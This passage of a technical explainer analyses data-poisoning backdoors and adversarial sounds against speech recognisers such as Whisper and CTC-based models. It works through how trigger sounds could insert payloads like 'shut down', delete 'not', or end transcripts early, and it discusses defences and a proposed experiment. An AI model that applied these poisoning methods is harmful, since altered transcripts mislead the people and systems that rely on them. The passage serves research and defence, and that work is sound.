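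The poisoned share also depends on whether it is measured against the whole dataset or one language. 250 segments would make up about 0.00004% of the 5 million hours used to train the current large Whisper model, but 0.2% of the data for a language with 1,000 hours. The attack is equally easy in both cases if only the number of poisoned segments matters, but speakers of less common languages are much more exposed if the share matters.

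### Does the constant number carry over to speech?

Some evidence suggests that speech recognisers learn from very rare examples. In *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023) made a synthetic voice read seven random words at four times normal speed. They added such clips to LibriSpeech's roughly 1,000 hours of speech and fine-tuned two speech recognisers on the combined data. Models trained without the sped-up clips got nearly every character wrong when transcribing them. Models trained with the clips could transcribe those clips but not new ones made in the same way, so they must have memorised the ones in their training data.

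To measure this, Wang and colleagues ranked each clip's error rate against those of 20,000 similar clips that the model had not heard. The score, called exposure, is

exposure = log₂(number of unheard clips) − log₂(rank of the training clip)

A clip that the model transcribes better than all 20,000 others gets the maximum exposure, about 14.3. Clips that occurred 16 times in training almost always reached this maximum in the larger model. In a follow-up, *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024), clips that occurred only once still had an average exposure of 4.8, which corresponds to a rank in about the top 4%.

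Whisper's training schedule would also help a poisoner. Radford and colleagues trained the original models for two to three passes over the data, in about a million updates of 256 segments each. If 250 poisoned segments were scattered at random through such a large collection, few would share an update, so about 500 to 750 updates would include one. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack's success depends on the number of separate updates that include poisoned data, because their attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same update.

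Learning a backdoor takes much more than memorising a clip, because a backdoor has to work on recordings the model has never heard. Wang and colleagues' models did not generalise in this way, but their clips were not designed to teach a common rule. LibriSpeech is also several hundred times smaller than Whisper's training data.

The main reason for doubt is that the audio determines most of the correct output. A language model could plausibly continue a trigger phrase in many ways, and the poison only has to make one of them more likely. But when a person clearly says "do not move the forklift until noon", there is one right transcript. A poisoned example that removes "not" has to overcome millions of hours of ordinary examples that trained the model to transcribe what is said. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues could hardly detect any memorisation when they used clips at normal speed,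 because models that had never been trained on the clips already transcribed them well.

But an attacker can add a payload without replacing any spoken words. Bartolini and colleagues added the trigger sound to the recording and the payload to the transcript, leaving the original speech and its transcription unchanged. The model then only has to learn what to write for a stretch without speech, where the audio gives little evidence of the right text. Whisper already fills such stretches with phrases from its training data. The phrases that Barański and colleagues list include "transcript emily beynon", which looks like a single transcriber's credit. This suggests that text from a tiny part of the web can surface in the finished model's output, although that credit could have appeared in a great many files.

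The choice of trigger probably matters just as much. Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase almost never appeared in the clean text, so adding more clean text added almost no counterexamples to the poison. An unusual artificial tone might have the same advantage in speech. A car horn wouldn't, because a large web collection contains many horns with correct transcripts, and doubling the collection roughly doubles their number. The amount of poison would then have to grow with the dataset for the attack to keep working.

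One result from Hu and colleagues seems to point the other way. They also tried an everyday trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic", and at a 0.1% rate it set off the payload for 92.7% of prompts, far more than the rare characters did. But such paths, though they look ordinary, are presumably scarce in web text. They also appeared in the user's own request, whereas the rare characters sat in a block of background text that the agent could ignore.

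The evidence also has a gap on model size. Souly and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million parameters. Whisper models range from 39 million to 1.55 billion, and Bartolini and colleagues attacked the 39-million-parameter one. Even for text models, the evidence on size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoors worked better in larger models, but Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of it after clean instruction training.

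The number of poisoned segments needed could plausibly stay roughly constant as the collection grows if the trigger sound is rare and the payload is added where nobody is speaking. The number probably grows with the collection if the sound is common or the payload contradicts clear speech. Even in the first case, nobody knows whether it is closer to 250 or to many thousands.

### The missing experiment

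As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have poisoned a speech recogniser during large-scale pretraining, the initial training on the whole collection. Bartolini et al. and Krčo et al. both backdoored Whisper by further training OpenAI's finished model. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) covers speech language models, but it also starts from audio encoders that were already trained, and poisons 5% of the transcription examples.

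The closest work on large speech models changes the weights directly. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) downloaded HuBERT and WavLM, two encoders pretrained on unlabelled audio, which other developers fine-tune. They trained each encoder further so that a trigger such as a siren or a barking dog pushed its output towards one fixed vector, whatever the person was saying. The backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning and worsened results across nine tasks. But this attacker publishes a tampered checkpoint and doesn't need access to the original training data, so the experiment can't show how many web uploads would have the same effect.

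The missing experiment is feasible without OpenAI's data, and Souly and colleagues' design would carry over fairly directly. Researchers could plant the same number of poisoned segments in open collections of, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, train a model on each, and see whether the attack's success rate falls as the collection grows. Ngo and colleagues have already shown that outsiders can assemble a million hours of captioned web audio and train recognisers on it. The test should run the poisoned segments through the collection's filters first, since any that are removed can't affect the model.

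## CTC: a label for every frame

A training example, whether clean or poisoned, pairs a whole recording with a whole transcript and does not mark which sound goes with which word. If a clip contains a car horn and its transcript ends in "shut down", the model has to learn the connection itself. How it does so depends on the part of the network that turns the encoder's vectors into text.

The simplest decoder design is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) introduced. Whisper uses a more elaborate decoder, but many other speech recognition models use CTC, and its structure makes some attacks harder.

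### Blanks and repeats

A three-second recording of "do not move the forklift until noon" has 150 frames of 20 milliseconds each, but the sentence has only 35 characters, counting the spaces. A fixed rule such as four frames per character would fail because people speak at different speeds. Marking by hand where each letter begins and ends is impractical for thousands of hours of audio. Before CTC, networks that labelled single frames needed either training recordings marked this way or a second kind of model to divide the audio.

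CTC gives every frame exactly one label. The label is either a piece of text, such as a character, or a special blank, which adds nothing to the transcript. A blank is different from the space between words, and it doesn't mean silence, since a frame in the middle of a vowel can be blank too. To get the transcript, the software merges neighbouring frames that have the same label and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, the eight frames

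n n o – – o o n

first become "n o – o n" and then "noon". Without the blanks in the middle, the two o's would merge and leave "non". In *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, Hannun (2017) makes the same point with "hello", which would otherwise come out as "helo".

Under this rule, a transcript can't have more labels than the recording has frames, so a trigger's length limits how much text can fit on its frames. A half-second horn covers 25 frames, enough for the nine characters of "shut down". The labels also have to follow the order of the sounds. That suits transcription but not translation, where a word from the end of the speech may belong at the start of the text. Whisper also translates, so it couldn't easily have relied on CTC alone.

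### Adding up the labellings

For each frame, the network gives every possible label a probability. CTC multiplies these along one labelling of the whole recording, then adds up the results for all labellings that reduce to the same text:

P(text | audio) = Σ p(1, label 1) × p(2, label 2) × … × p(T, label T)

The sum runs over every labelling that reduces to the text. T is the number of frames, and p(t, label t) is the probability the network gives to the labelling's label at frame t.

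Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "a" and 0.4 to the blank. There are four possible labellings.

| Labelling | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | a |
| a – | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
| – a | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
| – – | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | (empty) |

The text "a" therefore has a probability of 0.84 and the empty text 0.16. The text "aa" is impossible here because it would need a third frame for the blank between its letters.

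Summing over labellings can give a different transcript from the single most likely labelling. If the two probabilities were swapped, so that "a" had 0.4 and the blank 0.6, the most likely labelling would be two blanks, at 0.36, but the three labellings for "a" would add up to 0.64. Software often picks the most likely label in each frame, which Graves and colleagues call best path decoding. Here it would return an empty transcript, even though "a" is more likely. This shortcut works well when the network puts most of its probability on one labelling.

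### The forward algorithm

Real recordings have too many labellings to list. For 100 frames and a text of 50 letters, Hannun gives a count of about 10⁴⁰. The forward algorithm computes the same sum by merging labellings that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame, because they can all continue in the same ways.

It starts by writing the text with a blank before, after and between the letters, so "a" becomes a list of three positions: blank, "a", blank. Then it goes through the frames in order. For each position s it keeps α(t, s), the total probability of all the ways to label the first t frames that end at that position. From one frame to the next, a labelling can stay at its position or move forward by one:

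α(t, s) = [α(t−1, s) + α(t−1, s−1)] × p(t, label at s)

A labelling can also skip the blank between two different letters, which adds α(t−1, s−2) to the sum in the brackets. The blank between two identical letters has to stay, because they would merge without it. The algorithm fills in this table for the two-frame example.

| Position | After frame 1 | After frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank before "a" | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
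| "a" | 0.6 | (0.6 + 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.60 |
| Blank after "a" | 0 | (0 + 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.24 |

A complete labelling ends either on the last letter or on the blank after it, so the answer is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, as before. For 100 frames and 50 letters, the table would have 101 rows and 100 columns, so about 10,000 small calculations replace the 10⁴⁰ products.

Training also uses a backward pass that starts from the last frame. Together, the two passes give the share of the correct text's probability that goes through each label at each frame. In the example, labellings that begin with "a" contribute 0.60 of the 0.84, or 71%. The network gave "a" 60% in the first frame, so training pushes it up. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the push on each label's score equals the gap between these two percentages, here about 11 percentage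 points.

A CTC model would presumably learn a payload in the same way. At first, no frame gives the letters of "shut down" much probability, so training raises their probability across many frames. But the speech differs between poisoned clips while the horn is always there, so the letters' probability should rise most consistently in the horn's frames. Defenders can use the per-frame probabilities too. Peng and colleagues' subtitle filter scores how well a text fits them.

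### What independence costs a short trigger

Multiplying the frame probabilities is correct only if the frames' labels are independent of one another given the encoder's vectors. Graves and colleagues ensured this for CTC by allowing no connections from the network's output back into the network.

The assumption makes transcripts worse. Hannun gives the example of someone saying "triple A", which a transcriber could also write as "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the next should almost certainly be "A" and not "r". A CTC model can't take its own first letter into account, so it may mix the two spellings. Developers often add a separate language model, which usually improves accuracy. It would do little against a payload like "shut down", because the phrase is ordinary English.

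Against a short trigger, however, independence helps the defender. Suppose an attacker wants a brief noise to wipe out the sentence that follows it. Suppose also that the sentence has 20 frames in which the network is confident of a letter and gives the blank a probability of only 0.05. The labelling that blanks them all has a probability of

0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

When a decoder predicts each token from the ones before it, one early mistake can lead to more, but in CTC, blanking the first letter makes it no easier to blank the second. For the all-blank labelling to reach even 50% probability, the attack would have to raise the blank's probability from 0.05 to about 0.97 in each of the 20 frames, including those long after the noise stops.

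CTC gives less protection against smaller changes. Graves and colleagues observed that a trained CTC network tends to mark each letter with a brief spike of probability and to predict blanks in between. Removing "not" from the forklift sentence might therefore mean changing only three frames. If a blank has probability 0.05 at each of those frames, the chance of blanking all three is 1 in 8,000, which is small but far higher than 10⁻²⁶.

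Adding a payload during a pause may be easier still, since there are no letters to override and the trigger can act on its own frames. But the attack must make the CTC model output every label in the phrase in the right order, each on a separate frame. A decoder with a built-in language model can make this easier, because once it has output "shut", "down" is a likely continuation.

### What the encoder can carry

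CTC predicts each label independently of the other labels, but the encoder has already mixed information from across the recording before CTC makes these predictions. Even the 2006 network processed each recording forwards and backwards. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, explain that the Conformer, a common type of speech encoder, captures both local sound patterns and "long-range global dependencies". In one of Yang and colleagues' designs, every position that predicts a label has direct access to the whole encoded utterance.

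A network trained on poisoned clips could therefore learn to encode a horn's presence in the vectors of frames far from it. If all 20 vectors contained that information, the network could separately assign the blank a probability of 0.99 at each frame. The all-blank labelling would then have a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. CTC's assumption would still hold exactly, but it would no longer prevent the horn from producing an empty transcript.

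If the horn sounds before the sentence and the payload comes at the end of the transcript, CTC's fixed order prevents the payload from landing on the horn's frames. The encoder would have to carry information about the horn across the whole sentence, which is probably harder to learn than writing the payload where the horn is.

The experiments so far leave this case open. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) found that a CTC model resisted almost all of their crafted sounds, but nobody had trained its encoder to spread a trigger. Krčo and colleagues trained a backdoor into a CTC model and reached a 97.0% success rate, so independence doesn't rule backdoors out. However, their trigger was a person's voice, which is present in every frame of that person's speech, so the encoder didn't need to spread it.

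In some variants of CTC, a provisional label at one frame can also affect the final label at another. *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR* (2021) describes a model that predicts labels partway through the encoder and feeds them into the later layers. This should help with cases like "triple A", but it also gives a payload that appears early in the network another way to affect distant frames.

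### Transducers add a memory

*Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) extended CTC to create the transducer, which has an encoder and a prediction network that reads only the text output so far. At each step, the original version adds the two networks' scores for every possible token and for a null output, which serves as the blank. If the model outputs a token, it stays at the same frame and feeds the token to the prediction network, and if it outputs null, it moves to the next frame.

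The forward algorithm needs only a small change:

α(t, u) = α(t−1, u) × null(t−1, u) + α(t, u−1) × next(t, u−1)

Here α(t, u) is the total probability of reaching frame t after writing the first u tokens of the text. The other two terms are the probabilities of choosing null and of writing the text's next token, and both depend on the frame and the text so far.

In the two-frame example, suppose again that "a" has a probability of 0.6 and null 0.4 while the text is empty. Suppose also that once the model has written "a", the prediction network raises null to 0.9, making another "a" unlikely. Writing "a" at the first frame and nothing more has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486. Writing it only at the second has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216. The text "a" therefore has a total probability of 0.702, the empty text has 0.16, and texts with more than one "a" make up the rest.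 CTC couldn't make this adjustment, because its probabilities at the second frame stay the same whatever label the first frame gets.

Graves measured errors in speech sounds rather than words on TIMIT, a small collection of read English sentences. The error rate was 23.2% for the transducer and 25.5% for CTC. The transducer also had about 50% more weights, so the memory may not account for the whole improvement.

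The memory gives a trigger a second way to affect later text, because once the model writes a payload, that payload changes the prediction network's scores from then on. But the memory doesn't change when the model writes nothing, so it wouldn't help a trigger that only erases the next sentence. The model would still have to choose null at each frame. Lu and colleagues found a transducer easier to mislead than a CTC model and suspect the transducer's memory is the reason, though that explanation fits poorly where the aim was an empty transcript.

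A newer version, the token-and-duration transducer (TDT), also predicts how many frames to skip at each step. This saves time because the model no longer has to decide at every frame, but a poisoned TDT model could perhaps learn to skip a short word such as "not".

### Current models

CTC is still common. Srivastav and colleagues count 26 open models on their leaderboard with a CTC decoder and 8 with some form of transducer, compared with 44 whose decoders generate text token by token, as Whisper's does. A few models have two decoders and appear in the count twice. The table compares four systems on short English recordings. Speed is the number of hours of audio a model transcribes in one hour of computing.

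| Model | Decoder | Word error rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Attention | 5.42% | 525 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | TDT | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Attention | 7.44% | 146 |

On short recordings, the CTC model is about as accurate as Whisper and almost 19 times as fast, partly because it predicts each frame's label independently of the others and so can label all the frames at once. On long recordings, its error rate is 12.9%, compared with Whisper's 11.2%. Even on short recordings, it ranks only 34th on the leaderboard, though no other CTC model ranks higher.

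NVIDIA's *Featured Models* lists Parakeet as a family that combines one type of encoder with a CTC, transducer or TDT decoder. Sekoyan and colleagues trained the 25-language Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 on about 660,000 hours of audio, close to the size of Whisper's original collection, though much of it is pseudo-labeled. The model's frames last 80 milliseconds, so a half-second horn would cover only about six of them. NVIDIA also uses a 600-million-parameter transducer in *Nemotron ASR streaming*, which transcribes English while the speaker is still talking. A related model, Nemotron 3.5 ASR, covers 40 combinations of language and region (NVIDIA, 2026).

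Meta has also built large CTC models. For *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) trained versions with encoders of 300 million to 7 billion parameters, covering more than 1,600 languages. The CTC part is a single layer that turns each 20-millisecond frame's vector into character probabilities, so the encoder does nearly all the processing. On 81 languages from FLEURS, the largest version got 7.3% of characters wrong on average, compared with 22.6% for Whisper large-v3.

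Keren and colleagues also paired encoders of the same sizes with a decoder that writes one token at a time. This cut the character error rate from 11.8% to 7.8% with the smallest encoder and from 7.3% to 5.6% with the largest. A big encoder may make up for some of the accuracy lost to CTC's independence assumption, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the added decoder has 1.2 billion parameters, about four times as many as the smallest encoder and only a fraction of the largest.

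Yang and colleagues put CTC on top of Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The CTC versions had word error rates at most 7% higher, in relative terms, than the same models generating text token by token, and they were 7 to 10 times faster. A model with CTC output can therefore contain a full language model, so the label "CTC" is a poor guide to how much context the model uses for each frame.

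CTC may also appeal to people adapting a model to a new language. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), fine-tuned CTC models had a median character error rate of 12.0%, against 14.8% for Whisper-style models and 28.4% for transducers. The CTC models also covered the most languages before fine-tuning, so their encoders may explain the lower error rate. In the one pair with the same pretrained encoder, CTC had a slightly higher error rate before fine-tuning, at 28.5% against 27.8%.

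### Combining CTC with an attention decoder

Several Whisper-style models train both kinds of output on one encoder. The training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is a weighted sum:

loss = w × CTC loss + (1 − w) × attention loss

*OWLS* (2025), a family of speech recognition and translation models, and *POWSM* (2025), a 350-million-parameter model that also transcribes speech sounds, both set w to 0.3. Training with CTC doesn't by itself protect the finished model if only the attention decoder produces the transcript. A poisoned transcript would train both the CTC part and the decoder towards the payload, unless the developer gave them different labels.

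CTC could give more protection if it also helps choose the text. *DiCoW* (2025) describes a version of Whisper with an added CTC output, where candidate transcripts are ranked by a weighted sum of the log-probabilities from CTC and the attention decoder. Suppose CTC has a weight of 0.3 and gives the correct sentence a probability near 1 and the empty transcript 10⁻²⁶. The empty transcript would then win only if the attention decoder gave it a probability more than 100 billion times that of the correct sentence. A sound that disrupts only the attention decoder would rarely cause that. However, a backdoor in the shared encoder could change both scores.

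IBM's Granite Speech uses CTC to save time. In *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026), the encoder's CTC output serves as a draft. Drafts that pass a test on the CTC output alone are accepted, and a language model checks the rest. In the most accurate setting, few drafts pass the test, and the system makes fewer errors than the language model does without drafts. In the fastest setting, transcription is 4.4 times as fast and the error rate is 12% higher. Nearly all drafts pass in this setting, so a payload in a draft would usually reach the transcript without the language model checking it.

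## Whisper's attention decoder and its control tokens

Whisper's decoder generates the transcript one token at a time and can attend to any part of the recording for each token, instead of labeling every frame. This design suits translation as well as transcription, but it also removes some of the protection that CTC gets from accounting for every frame.

### A clip's path through the encoder

Whisper's software resamples every recording to 16,000 measurements per second. A 30-second clip then becomes 3,000 spectrogram columns of 80 channels each, which the encoder reduces to 1,500 positions. The network adds a pattern of numbers to each position's vector to mark its place in the clip, because the later layers could not otherwise distinguish early sounds from late ones.

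The decoder normally receives all 1,500 encoder vectors, although *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) tries dropping some to reduce computation. *WhiSQA* (2025) uses these vectors to predict how good a recording sounds, so they must contain some information about noise as well as words. A decoder could therefore probably learn to react to a car horn without much change to the encoder.

### Sizes and later versions

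Radford and colleagues chose a standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, so that any improvement would come from the data rather than a new architecture. They trained it in five sizes. The table also includes turbo, a later version with far fewer decoder layers.

| Model | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Numbers per vector | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 4 | 384 | 39 million |
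| Base | 6 | 6 | 512 | 74 million |
| Small | 12 | 12 | 768 | 244 million |
| Medium | 24 | 24 | 1,024 | 769 million |
| Large | 32 | 32 | 1,280 | 1.55 billion |
| Turbo | 32 | 4 | 1,280 | 809 million |

OpenAI changed the large model's design very little between versions. It trained large-v2 for more passes over the data and added regularization. Large-v3 takes 128 frequency channels as input instead of 80 and has an extra language token for Cantonese.

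Turbo followed in October 2024, 11 months after the previous Whisper model, according to Willison's *Whisper large-v3-turbo model*. OpenAI cut large-v3's decoder from 32 layers to 4 and trained the smaller model further. According to Wolfram's *Whisper-V1 Multilingual Turbo*, this training left out the translation data. OpenAI estimates on its *Whisper* code page that turbo runs about eight times as fast as the large model. Turbo's average error rate on the Open ASR Leaderboard is 7.83%, compared with 7.44% for large-v3, so most of the accuracy on short English recordings doesn't depend on a deep decoder.

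Some models descended from Whisper replace its decoder. *Voxtral* (2025) shortens the encoder's output to a quarter of its length and passes it to a large language model. That model also generates one token at a time, so much of what follows applies to it too.

### The probability of a transcript

At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these:

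P(text | audio) = P(token 1 | audio, start) × P(token 2 | audio, start, token 1) × … × P(end | audio, start, all earlier tokens)

"Start" stands for the control tokens that open the output, and "end" for the one that closes it. The software usually picks the most likely token, adds it to the text, then predicts the next one.

Suppose for simplicity that each word of "do not move the forklift until noon" is one token. If the decoder gives each of the seven words and the end token a probability of 0.98, the transcript has a probability of 0.98⁸, or about 85%. This product has one factor per token, rather than one per frame as in CTC, and the formula doesn't require the decoder to use all the audio.

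### Cross-attention

Each decoder layer does two look-ups. Self-attention looks back over the text so far, and cross-attention looks at the audio. For cross-attention, the layer turns the decoder's current state into a query q, and turns the encoder's vector at each position f into a key k(f) and a value v(f). The query describes what the decoder is looking for, and the keys describe what each position offers. The look-up is then

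weight(f) = exp(q · k(f) / √d) / Σ exp(q · k(g) / √d)

result = Σ weight(f) × v(f)

The first sum runs over all 1,500 positions g and the second over all positions f. The product q · k(f) is large when query and key match. The number d is the length of the query, which is 64 in every Whisper model, so the formula divides each score by 8. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the values.

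Suppose the decoder has written "do not" and only three audio positions matter. After the division, a position in "move" scores 4, one in "not" scores 1 and one in a car horn scores 0. The weights are then 94%, 5% and 2%, so the result mostly reflects "move". If poisoned training raised the horn's score to 6, the horn would get 88% of the weight and "move" only 12%. A trigger that receives more attention therefore leaves less for the speech.

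Controlling one cross-attention look-up wouldn't be enough to determine the output, because each decoder layer runs several look-ups, called heads, in parallel. The tiny model has 24 cross-attention heads, turbo has 80 and the large model has 640.

In ordinary transcripts, the attention weights usually move forward through the recording as the text grows. *NPUsper* (2026), a system for running Whisper on phones, uses this pattern to decide which tokens to show, on the hypothesis that invented tokens break it. A payload might break it too. If a horn sounds before the forklift sentence and "shut down" comes after "noon", the decoder may have to attend back to the horn. It can do this in a single step, so the payload's late position is much less of an obstacle than it is for CTC. But if the horn comes last, the weights would move forward as usual and the check would not flag the payload.

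### The control tokens in order

Radford and colleagues wanted one network to identify languages, detect speech, transcribe and translate. They put the instructions for these tasks into the decoder's text as control tokens, which always come in the same order.

| Order | Control token | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of transcript | Where earlier text stops and new output begins |
| 2 | One of 99 languages, or "no speech" | Which language the speaker uses, or that there is nothing to transcribe |
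| 3 | Transcribe or translate | Whether to write in the spoken language or in English |
| 4 | No timestamps (optional) | Whether to leave out times |
| 5 | Start and end times around each caption (unless switched off) | When each piece of text begins and ends, to the nearest 20 milliseconds |
| 6 | End of text | That the output is finished |

The decoder learns to predict the language, task and time tokens in the same way as words, but in use the software supplies some of them. It always supplies the start token, and it asks for transcription unless the user requests translation. The model predicts the language token unless the user sets it in advance, which prevents an attacker from changing it through the audio.

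OpenAI's pipeline added the control tokens, but someone who uploads false captions could still affect them indirectly. For example, English captions on Spanish speech would get the "translate" token. If the pipeline treated uncaptioned audio as containing no speech, leaving speech uncaptioned would also teach the model to predict "no speech" for it.

### Earlier text as context

Whisper's standard procedure transcribes a recording longer than 30 seconds in several windows, starting each new window at the last timestamp predicted in the previous one. If that timestamp is too late, the software can skip speech.

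The software can also put the previous window's transcript before the start token. Radford and colleagues sometimes included the preceding text this way during training, hoping the decoder would learn to use it to resolve unclear audio. For instance, a name spoken clearly in the first window could help the decoder recognize a mumbled version in the second.

Feeding earlier text back to the decoder lowered the average word error rate over seven sets of long recordings from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised the rate on segments from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert* from 4.61% to 6.16%. Radford and colleagues warn that a mistake in one window can harm transcription of the next.

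A payload could spread the same way. If a horn makes the model write "shut down" in one window, the next window starts with that phrase in its context, even if the horn has stopped. The effect would probably fade where the speech is clear, but it might matter during a pause. OpenAI's model card describes an alternative procedure that splits the recording into slightly overlapping chunks and transcribes each independently, which prevents this spread but reduces accuracy somewhat.

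Users can also fill the same slot. OpenAI's guide for customers moving off hosted Whisper gives the example prompt "A support call about AC-42", which makes an unusual product name easier to recognise. The newer models have a separate field for such keywords, and OpenAI advises customers to check that hinted words don't appear in transcripts when nobody spoke them. Anyone who can write to that field, perhaps through a customer record that the software copies into it, can influence the transcript without changing the audio or the model.

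### How one token can change the whole output

The end token is the most useful control token to an attacker. In the earlier CTC example, the blank had a probability of 0.05 in each of 20 frames, so an empty transcript had a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Suppose Whisper's end token also has a probability of 0.05 at the first text step, where "do" has 0.94. The empty transcript then has a probability of 5%, because it depends on only that step. If an attack pushes the end token above "do" there, the software stops without transcribing the rest of the recording. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did this with a crafted sound and emptied more than 97% of transcripts.

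The language token comes early, so it also affects everything after it. If the model labels English speech as German, the transcript may come out in German or as nonsense. The wrong task token could do similar damage, but a sound can't change that token if the software supplies it.

Radford and colleagues found the "no speech" token unreliable alone, so their procedure treats a window as silent only if the token's probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1 (about 37% per token). This makes the token less useful to an attacker, who would have to raise its probability and also lower that of the text.

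Even without an attacker, Whisper sometimes stops early, skips the first words of a window or writes text unrelated to the recording. Radford and colleagues observed that larger models confused similar-sounding words less often, but that these other errors were more persistent. Whisper can invent text even when a recording contains speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions of speech. About 38% of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements. Unsupported content was more common in recordings with long pauses.

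Invented text can also repeat in a loop, because each repetition makes another more likely. Zolkepli tested this on 1,440 clips in which a known unit occurred a known number of times. At the 95th percentile, large-v3's output contained the same number of repetitions as the audio, while turbo's contained 18.3 times as many. Turbo's shorter decoder or its additional training may be responsible.

Whisper's own software checks for such failures. It transcribes a window again, with more randomness, if the average log-probability falls below −1 or the text compresses unusually well, as repeated phrases do. These checks would offer little protection against a backdoor, because a successfully backdoored model would write "shut down" with high confidence, and two words hardly compress. Many companies also run Whisper in other software, which Zolkepli warns lacks most of these controls.

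### Training on a poisoned pair

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which adds up how surprising each token of the label is:

loss = −Σ log P(token | audio, earlier tokens of the label)

The training loss sums over the text tokens and the control tokens after the start token. It excludes text from the previous window, which the decoder reads but isn't trained to predict. During training, the decoder sees the label's earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones.

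In this example, the forklift recording has a horn at the end and "shut down" added to its transcript. The table uses invented probabilities to show what a model that has never seen such a pair might do.

| Tokens in the label | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| English, transcribe, no timestamps | 0.98 each | 0.06 |
| do not move the forklift until noon | 0.98 each | 0.14 |
| shut | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
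| down | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| End of text | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The word "shut" accounts for 86% of the total of 10.72. The model initially predicted the end token after "noon", so training lowers that token's probability there and raises the probability of "shut". "Down" needs a much smaller increase because it follows "shut". Most of what the model has to learn is therefore whether to stop after "noon" or begin the payload.

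The other poisoned clips also train the network to raise the probability of "shut" at the point where the speech ends. Their sentences differ, but they all contain the horn. Clean clips raise the probability of the end token at that point instead. The network can fit both groups by making its prediction depend on the horn. A longer payload with an unusual name or amount would add more unlikely tokens, and every poisoned clip would raise the probability of each one.

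Suppose the attacker instead removes "not", so that the label reads "do move the forklift until noon". The model already predicts nine of the ten tokens in the loss well. The exception is "move", because the audio contains "not" at that point. If "move" has a probability of 0.001 there, its loss is 6.91, and the losses for the other nine tokens total 0.18.

The single surprise is nearly as large as in the first case, but it is harder for the model to learn as a rule. The next poisoned sentence might be "do not open the valve", where the label raises the probability of "open" instead of "move". The model must learn to skip a clearly audible word and continue with whatever follows, but only when the trigger is present. Every clean recording of a spoken "not" trains it to do the opposite. If training averages the loss over tokens, a long sentence further dilutes the effect of the one changed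 word, and ignoring the poison adds very little to the model's loss.

A model learns to cut a transcript short more easily than to remove a word from the middle. The label "do not move" trains it to output the end token where it would otherwise predict "the". The end token is the same in every language and every sentence, so an attacker who wants missing text gets a training target as consistent as a fixed phrase without having to insert one. The missing text still contradicts clear speech, so training on clean examples would also work against this change.

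### The pull towards plausible transcripts

The same loss also protects the model. In the ideal case, a network that minimises it gives each token a probability equal to its share of the matching training examples. If nine clean recordings with a horn end normally for every poisoned one, "shut" gets a probability of about 10% after a horn, and software that always picks the most likely token would never write the payload. A rare trigger sound would appear in few clean recordings, so this protection would be weaker.

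Broad training data also makes Whisper robust to non-adversarial changes in audio. Radford and colleagues compared it with a model trained on LibriSpeech's audiobook readings. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on other datasets. When they added crowded-pub noise to recordings, Whisper did better than all 14 competing models once the noise was fairly loud.

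Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper's robustness to noise comes partly from the decoder's knowledge of language, which lets it fill in a word that noise has covered. They couldn't separate the decoder's contribution from the encoder's, and suggested training a CTC version without the decoder to find out. The pub noise they tested was ordinary noise, so the results don't show how well Whisper handles sound that someone has optimised against it.

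The decoder's knowledge of language helps most against attacks that would produce an odd sentence. "Do move the forklift until noon" is slightly odd, so a decoder trained on millions of captions should lean towards restoring the "not". That knowledge provides no basis for correcting "approve the transfer" to "reject the transfer", since both are good English.

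## Sounds that trigger an untampered model

Whisper copes well with everyday noise such as that of a crowded pub. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested it on noise designed to fool it. Without altering the model, they used its weights to compute small changes to each recording's waveform that made the correct transcript as unlikely as possible.

They measured loudness by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

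signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 35 dB, the noise has about 1/3,000 of the speech's power and is very hard to hear. The table gives word error rates on 75 LibriSpeech recordings.

| Model | No noise | White noise at 0 dB | Crafted noise at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% |
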